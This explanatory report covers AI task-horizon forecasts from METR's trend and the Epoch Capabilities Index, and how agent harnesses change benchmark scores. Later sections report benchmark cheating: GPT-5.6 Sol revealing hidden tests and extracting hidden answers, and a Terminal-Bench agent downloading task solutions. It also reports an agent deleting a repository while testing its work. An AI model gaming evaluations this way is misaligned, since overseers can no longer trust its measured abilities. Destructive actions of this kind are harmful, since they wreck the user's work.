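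An earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher still, at 870 minutes (14.5 hours). Akimov gives this figure in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, and it is about twice the 446 minutes on his trend line. He considers the gap of 1.43 standard deviations to be within normal variation. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, according to its changelog, and this probably explains most of the later drop to 12 hours.

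METR's measurements therefore support a doubling time shorter than 207 days for 2025, but they don't show whether 131 or 89 days better predicts later growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful results) and can't keep up that pace once this training uses a large share of their compute.

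Others expect growth to speed up, since an AI system that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon. In a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), a main contributor to the 2025 paper accepts that argument but warns that there is little data on how quickly doubling times might shrink. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this rate moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

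### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecast based only on release date is the same for every model released on the same day. To distinguish between those models, a forecaster can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines their scores on other benchmarks.

Models have rarely taken all the same tests, which makes a simple average misleading. A model that took only hard tests would look worse than a weaker model that took easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a formula that estimates the difficulty of the tests at the same time as the capability of the models:

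score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m (its ECI score), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's example uses WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59% and 72%.

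The formula depends only on the difference C_m − D_b, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability.

Unlike the principal components in Ruan and colleagues' work, this method doesn't need a complete table of scores. But it assumes that one number describes a model's abilities, which causes errors in forecasts of the task horizon. Differences between harnesses also affect the index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that many of the scores come from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model.

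### From the index to a horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then matched the capabilities to METR's horizons with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gives

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This version of C uses an older scale, on which GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The line fit log horizon with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that shared enough models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate.

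Ho and colleagues fitted the line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 40%. A random split puts older and newer models in both groups, so the test measures how well the line predicts models from the same period as those used in the fit. Measuring how well it predicts models released after the fit would take a backtest.

The formula's predictions for some well-known models show where it goes wrong:

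| Model | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 108 minutes | 94–110 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Both Claude models did much better on METR's tasks than the formula suggests. This fits another of Ho and colleagues' results, that some Claude models score higher than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a benchmark of images. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a single score for all abilities will probably underestimate a model that is unusually good at coding. (The reasoning settings may also differ between the two sets of results.)

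The same pattern appeared when Epoch AI predicted the horizons of three new models in December 2025. A news report by Mordi gives the R² as 0.92 and lists the predictions. METR later published estimates of all three horizons.

| Model | Predicted from the ECI | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | lower than GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours (original tasks), 5.3 hours (new tasks) |

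The prediction for Opus 4.5 was about half of METR's estimate and just below METR's January interval. The prediction for GPT-5.2 was about 40% below the estimate of 6 hours. (That estimate comes from Lee, who says that Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Akimov gives an earlier estimate of 6.6 hours.) The index also wrongly ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. METR had already measured that model when GPT-5.2 was the leader, so its time horizon was shorter than GPT-5.2's.

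An R² of 0.92 is compatible with errors of this size. If the horizons in a sample are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 minutes to 3 hours, an R² of 0.92 leaves a typical error of a factor of about 1.4, and an R² of 0.85 leaves about 1.5. The fit looks excellent because the horizons span a factor of 45. A forecaster comparing three models released within a month has to predict differences of less than a factor of 2, which is hardly more than the typical error.

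The index is also uncertain. Comparing the ECI scores and time horizons of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 suggests that the horizon doubles with roughly every 5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval alone covers a factor of about 2.6 in the predicted horizon.

A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from spring 2026, has to start from an estimated ECI score. According to a discussion in Todd's newsletter, outside observers thought the model was on the ECI's trend, though Epoch AI had not published a score for it. Epoch AI estimates that trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. Five months of growth at that rate after Gemini 3 Pro would add about 6 points, raising the predicted horizon from 4.9 hours to about 11. If Mythos outperformed the formula as much as earlier Claude models did, its horizon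 would be about 20 hours.

METR's data can't distinguish well between those two numbers. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Mythos at the upper edge of METR's range, roughly 16 hours. METR added the model to its chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Forecasting the index instead

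For a future model, the forecaster has to predict the index before converting it to a horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Under their formula, that rate gives a horizon doubling time of about 125 days. The later trend of 14 ECI points a year gives about 130 days, almost the same as METR's 131.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons. If METR's long tasks are easier than their estimated times suggest, the conversion will have the same error. Still, the index also uses many other benchmarks, so its steady rise is some evidence that the growth in horizons isn't limited to METR's tasks.

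Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks. Neither matches the 17 weeks they forecast, so the point forecast seems quite sensitive to how it is calculated.

Growth in the index has sped up before, which is a problem for any forecast that extends a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, and that the growth rate of METR's horizons rose by 40% in October of that year. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and increased their use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures that focus mainly on programming and mathematics,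 where software can check answers. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR study from November 2026 that used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If scores on Epoch AI's index sped up by the same factor and the conversion from scores to task horizon still held, the horizon would double about every 68 days. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a forecast based on compute would have missed the acceleration. The result covers only Anthropic's models, some of which are unreleased.

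### Does a better harness lengthen the horizon?

METR chooses the harness for each new model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so its trend includes any gains from choosing harnesses well.

METR mostly uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one.

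Critics have suggested that native harnesses would produce longer horizons because developers put so much work into them. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in Claude Code with its horizon in ReAct, and GPT-5's horizon in Codex with its horizon in Triframe. To account for chance, METR used bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons each time.

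| Model | Native harness | METR's harness | Share of samples in which the native harness won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the comparison was almost an exact tie. GPT-5 did better in Triframe in about 85% of samples, which isn't enough to rule out chance. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

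In these runs, harnesses designed for use with a person could also go wrong when no person was there. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 completed a four-step plan, realised that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Those failures are part of the main objection to the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and involve no human input. Claude Code can send subagents to search a large codebase, and both native harnesses encourage to-do lists for long jobs. These features probably help less on METR's tasks than in a large, unfamiliar project with a developer checking the work. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real use and that its setup of the two native harnesses was still imperfect.

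The comparison also gave METR's harnesses a small advantage. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR used the better harness for each. In Codex, METR ran the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained for coding. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a forecaster because it equals 131 days of progress on the middle trend.

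When METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems, which used somewhat different harnesses and prompts. The comparison gives a better idea of how much results can differ between setups.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
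| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The average success rates of GPT-4o and o3 were significantly higher in Vivaria, and the other three differences could be due to chance. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran in both systems had almost the same horizons in each. A 34% increase in horizon equals about 56 days of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. So on METR's tasks, the harness seems to move a forecast by weeks or a few months, much less than the choice between doubling times does. This doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, where a better harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison.

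### Where the measurements run out

METR can find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% only if its suite includes tasks that the agent usually fails. The best agents now succeed on many of the longest tasks in the suite. The January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed runs on only five of the 31, so METR estimated the lengths of the rest. If those estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons will be too long, while older models' horizons will hardly change. This would alter the doubling time, and a METR author raises it in a note on limitations as a possible source of error in the apparent acceleration of 2025.

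GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June 2026, exposed a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In some runs, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

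| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Leaving out the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

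The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or roughly 600 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. This gap makes the result useless for choosing between the trends. Extended from Opus 4.5 to late June 2026, the 207-day trend predicts 11 hours, the 131-day trend 17 hours and the 89-day trend 28 hours. The standard method's estimate almost exactly matches the slowest trend, but its interval includes all three forecasts. The interval that leaves out cheating includes only the two faster trends' forecasts.

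METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but the model then can't serve as an independent test of the trend. The harness may also have contributed to the problem, since METR believes that a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

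METR has since tried to extend its range with a new task suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

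Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts from METR's trend, including those that use the ECI, greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, he says, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

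Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but that performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. A constant gap would shorten the horizon for real work without changing its doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the doubling time wrong as well. Four months is a short period for showing this, since it covers only about one doubling at METR's recent rate. Employees may also give AI systems harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

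## What a harness does and how it changes a score

Changing the harness had little effect on METR's task horizons but a large effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing whole harnesses can't explain such results, because two harnesses usually differ in their prompts, tools, handling of history and stopping rules all at once. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one mechanism at a time.

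Most of this evidence comes from two studies. For *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a small harness in which three mechanisms can be turned on or off. They used it to run two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, three times on each of 107 medical tasks. The tasks cover clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, data processing, and browser work such as resolving an insurance denial.

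*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for coding. It used three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, and ran each setting once on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Trimming or summarising history

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. An agent's history grows with every tool result, so a long run may fill the window. Some harnesses end the run at that point. Others shorten old tool results, or have the model summarise its earlier steps and continue from the summary. The shorter history may leave out a detail the model needs later.

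In MH-Lab, Wang and colleagues limited each prompt to 65,536 tokens, and the harness summarised older steps when the prompt reached about 50,000. When they turned summaries off, Qwen's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, and GPT-OSS's fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. The history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65. On the clinical calculations, where only one run exceeded the limit, neither model's score changed by more than 0.01.

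*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a simpler rule on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, also with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the control runs, the harness kept the whole transcript and stopped when the transcript filled the window. In the treatment runs, the harness began shortening old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more the older a result was. In one run, this reduced a 26,684-character result to 512 characters.

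| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, whole transcript | Tasks solved, old results shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The effect is large in the smallest window because many control runs filled it before the model had changed any code. Lewis's estimates imply that half of the control runs would do so on tasks that require reading about 14,500 tokens before the first edit. Shortening old results raised that figure by a factor of about 2.5. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, so the rule could save very few runs.

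The gain in the smallest window is unlikely to be due to chance, since the model solved 34 tasks only with the treatment and 5 only without it. But shortening may not explain the whole gain, because the treatment also detected repeated failures and automatically corrected some commands. With the same settings and window, three other models solved 9 to 31 more tasks.

Fan and colleagues tried four ways of managing history: shortening old results, shortening them but storing the originals for later retrieval, summarising, and a combination of all three. These are the average gains over a harness that ends the run when the window is full, in percentage points:

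| Context window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Without context management, 79% of SWE-bench Verified runs overflowed the smallest context window and 9% overflowed the largest. The four methods had similar success rates, though the combination was usually the cheapest. Storing the originals didn't help, because models rarely retrieved them. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered retrieval, no model used it.

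Preventing a context overflow raises the score only if the model could have solved the task with more room. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't shorten history. Eleven runs overflowed, but most were on tasks the model also failed in Claude Code and OpenCode, which do shorten history.

### Exposing tools

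The list of tools that a harness puts in every prompt can be long. Liu and Han measured 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. To save space, some harnesses leave most tools out of the prompt and give the model a function to search for them.

In MH-Lab, Wang and colleagues hid the tools, so the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general function called `tool_call`. Both models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, found the tools but often requested them directly by name, and the harness rejected those requests. This happened at least once in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs. Hiding the tools tripled the tokens used in those runs without changing the average score. It also lowered Qwen's score on the patient-history questions by 0.14 and GPT-OSS's on the browser tasks by 0.15. At least 98% of the rejected requests followed a successful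 search, so the problem was the extra step needed to run the tool. Claude Code avoids that step by letting the model call a tool directly after finding it.

Hermes, an open-source harness, has a similar search function. Turning it off raised Qwen's success rate on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50. With it off, GPT-OSS used the browser in all 24 runs, up from 3, but still completed none of the tasks.

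Fan and colleagues compared a full set of file, search and shell tools with a shell alone:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
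| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its shell-only Terminal-Bench runs ended after such a call. The largest Nemotron model often combined several operations in one command, which cut its cost on SWE-bench Verified by 53%.

Mistral's results show that a model's need for special tools also depends on the task. With all the tools available, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified. When it had only the shell, a third of its SWE-bench Verified runs ended without editing a file. (On Terminal-Bench, the differences for all but the smallest model could be due to chance. The shell-only version also lacked some automatic checks on edits, so the comparison is between two complete interfaces.)

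### Planning aids

In both harnesses, the planning aid is a tool the model uses to write and update a list of steps. The harness stores the list and adds the current version to every later prompt. This can remind the model of unfinished work, but it uses tokens and does nothing to make the plan correct.

Removing planning from MH-Lab lowered GPT-OSS's success rate on the browser tasks by 0.18 and cut its median run from 176.5 turns to 63. Qwen's success rate on those tasks didn't change. On the clinical calculations, however, the number of Qwen runs with no valid answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96, mainly because more runs timed out. The average score fell by only 0.02, but it started at only 0.10.

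In Fan and colleagues' tests, planning raised the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, its median run lasted 5 turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it edited anything. Planning cut costs by about 30% for the largest Nemotron model and for Mistral, mostly because the models took fewer steps to recheck finished edits. Their success rates were 2.0 and 0.4 points lower, respectively, with planning, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

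GPT-OSS needed the plan on browser tasks and Qwen did not, even though GPT-OSS is much larger. A model's tendency to stop too early on a given kind of task may predict whether it needs a planning aid better than its size does.

### Checking and retrying

Checks can catch mistakes before grading. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks, using seven coding models. The table gives the range of average gains for each type of check, in percentage points.

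| Type of check | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request to check or continue when the model tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a second model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Review by a second model gave the most consistent gains and raised costs by at most 25%. It cost 48% to 76% more to reject the agent's attempt to finish and make it continue. But the reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, so the gains from review come partly from adding another model, not from the harness alone.

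The results for individual models are also noisy. The published percentages imply that Zhang and colleagues used fewer than 30 tasks from each benchmark, with three attempts per task. With one form of review, Kimi K2.7 Code gained 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, while GLM-5.2 lost 3.

Checking can also lower a score by turning right answers into wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right with probability s, and a check repairs a fraction a of its wrong answers but breaks a fraction b of its right ones. The success rate then changes by

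(1 − s)a − sb

For an agent that is right 80% of the time, repairing a fifth of its wrong answers adds 4 points, but breaking one in twenty of its right answers cancels that gain. *Vestrum* (2026) reports that a harness rechecked every final answer against the original files and rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9.

Checking its work can sometimes cause an agent to fail a task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.7-Max set up a code repository that would deploy a website automatically. Following an instruction to test its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the deployment script. It didn't restore everything and failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

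Retrying carries a different risk, because the first attempt may have worked. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, a second attempt could pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the action took effect before trying again.

### Stopping and submitting an answer

Some harnesses end a run when the model is stuck, as well as when it stops requesting tools or reaches a limit. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical tool requests in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

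Limits on the length of a single reply can also end a run early. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks in several harnesses. Claude Code's limit cut off replies in 52 runs, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after a cut-off reply, and 34 of its runs ended that way, of which 33 failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with this model. If all 33 had succeeded, its score would have been only 7.4 points higher, so the cut-off replies can't explain the whole gap.

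An agent can also finish its work without submitting an answer. Wang and colleagues write the average score in a harness as

score = r × q

where r is the share of runs that produce an answer and q is the average score of those answers. They ran five models in five product harnesses and measured both parts on the clinical calculations and patient-history questions. On the patient histories, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B produced an answer in 57% to 91% of runs, depending on the harness. On the questions it answered in every harness, its accuracy was between 87% and 90%. The choice of harness therefore mainly affected whether Gemma answered at all.

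In nine of the ten combinations of model and task type, answer rates differed more between harnesses than did scores on the questions answered under every harness. That count slightly overstates how common the pattern was, because scores on the clinical calculations were so low that they had little room to differ. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much variation in the overall score would come from r alone and from q alone. By that fairer measure, the answer rate was the larger source of variation in seven of the ten combinations.

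A reminder to submit can recover some of these lost answers. ZeroClaw, one of the five harnesses, has an optional check that prompts the model if the answer file is missing. Turning it on raised Qwen's score on the patient-history questions from 0.42 to 0.51. A similar check in Hermes prompted GPT-OSS to submit four more answers, but all four were wrong.

The grader's rules also affect the score. On the patient-history questions, 17% of answers appeared only in the model's final message. Wang and colleagues counted them, but a grader that read only the answer file would have given them zero.

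### When a mechanism can change the score

If a mechanism operates in a fraction p of runs, switching it off can change the success rate by at most p. Wang and colleagues found that the product harnesses summarised history in only 2% to 5% of runs when models had their full context windows of 131,072 or 262,144 tokens. Summaries could therefore add at most 2 to 5 percentage points there, compared with the 39 points they added for Qwen on the browser tasks in MH-Lab. Three of the products also offered models "skills", or packaged instructions for particular jobs, but no model used one.

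This may help explain why Liu and Han found that switching between production harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same harness. If few runs on a benchmark trigger the mechanisms that differ between harnesses, switching will have little effect on the score.

Even if a mechanism runs often, the model must be able to use its interface. MH-Lab's tool search did not meet this condition because the models defaulted to calling tools by name. Post-training can change that default, so a tool format that hurts one model's performance may suit its successor.

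A forecaster therefore can't add a fixed number of points for a better harness. In Fan and colleagues' tests, managing history raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 36 points at the smallest context window and 3 at the largest, with the same four models. Larger windows should make history management less important on today's benchmarks, but longer tasks will fill those windows too.

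## Leaderboard scores when only the harness changes

Public leaderboards show much larger score gaps between harnesses than METR found when it compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. The table below lists the best-known examples, some of which are better documented than others.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, ran both ARC-AGI-3 evaluations itself and describes them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, reports its scores for a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. Teams could submit results for their own agents to Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2* preserves the leaderboard from March 2026. The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which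 took them from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | – | – | up to 11 | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | up to 15 | Epoch AI |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (Scale's harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
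| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 | *SWE-bench Verified Mini* |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 | *SWE-bench Verified Mini* |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini, low effort | 6% (HAL Generalist) | 54% (SWE-agent) | 48 | *SWE-bench Verified Mini* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 23.8 | Wizwand |
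| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | 37.2 | ARC Prize |

In most of these rows, something besides the harness changed as well, or may have.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Epoch AI's figures are the largest differences it found for each model. Its post doesn't include the scores or the names of the harnesses, so readers can't check whether the agents had the same time and token limits.

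Scores can also change with the interface used to reach the model. Epoch AI cites a report from OpenAI that its newer programming interface raised SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between two interfaces on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Many companies host open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, so scores can also vary by host. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, which lowered the scores.

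Smaller gaps are common on this benchmark. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* gives scores for six models in at least two of three coding harnesses: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was about 3 points, with gaps of 7.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.8% in Claude Code and 83.4% in OpenCode.

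The SWE-Bench Pro gap depends on a 55.4% score for Claude Opus 4.5 that may be wrong. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists Opus 4.5 at 52%, averaged over five attempts, and gives 55.4% as the score of a different model, MiniMax M2.5. The matching 55.4% scores may be a coincidence. Using 52% for Opus 4.5 would reduce the gap to about 6 points.

Even if both scores are right, the swap changed several things at once. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a change in execution, tools and context. Claude Code may also use a second model. The SWE-rebench team, which runs another coding benchmark, suspects that Claude Code's results with Opus 4.5 partly reflect its use of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for some actions.

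### A general-purpose harness on coding tasks

HAL's gaps are largest for coding, partly because its two harnesses have different purposes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-agent as a harness with a custom interface for editing code in a repository. The HAL Generalist Agent is a multi-purpose harness that the paper also uses for scientific and customer-service tasks.

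How much a model's score drops in the general harness depends heavily on the task. With o4-mini at low effort, the general harness was 48 points behind SWE-agent on the coding tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, *o4-mini Low (April 2025)* shows the same model scoring 15.6% in the general harness and 17.8% in a specialised one, a difference of one task out of 45. The gap for GPT-4.1 also varies by task. It is 42 points on the coding tasks, but *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* shows a gap of 18 points on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and 0.6 points on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research.

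Some of the lowest coding scores may come from technical failures. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one harness and 0% in another, and the 0% run cost more ($586 compared with $483). Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently, and report that a change to OpenAI's API for o3 and o4-mini broke several of them. They fixed the faults they found, but a remaining incompatibility is a plausible explanation for o3's 0% score.

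Most HAL entries also come from a single run of 50 tasks. One agent using Claude Opus 4.1 was run twice without changes and scored 54% and 68%, a 14-point difference. The 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance alone, but its 95% interval is roughly 16 to 52 points if the two Sonnet runs are treated as independent.

### Terminal-Bench entries that came into question

The 24-point range for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the difference between the best and worst of ten entries. The median entry scored about 72%, and Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness, scored 62.9%.

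ForgeCode's developers seem to have tuned it, the top entry, with this benchmark in mind. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)* (2026) reports 81.8% with both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, after changes that made GPT-5.4 behave as reliably as Opus 4.6. Such changes may also help users, but some of the gain could be specific to the benchmark's 89 tasks.

Terminal-Bench later found that some of ForgeCode's passes weren't legitimate. The agent starts each run by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several trials it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those trials to zero. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* lists the entry at 79.8% in late April, 2 points lower than before. The rescoring probably explains the drop, which left most of the gap in place.

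Terminal-Bench removed two other agents from the leaderboard. OB-1's program contained encrypted solutions, and its developer apologised publicly. Pilot uploaded each task's tests during setup, which its developer called an accident. Terminal-Bench announced that it would require a full record of every passing trial and use an AI judge to check the records for cheating.

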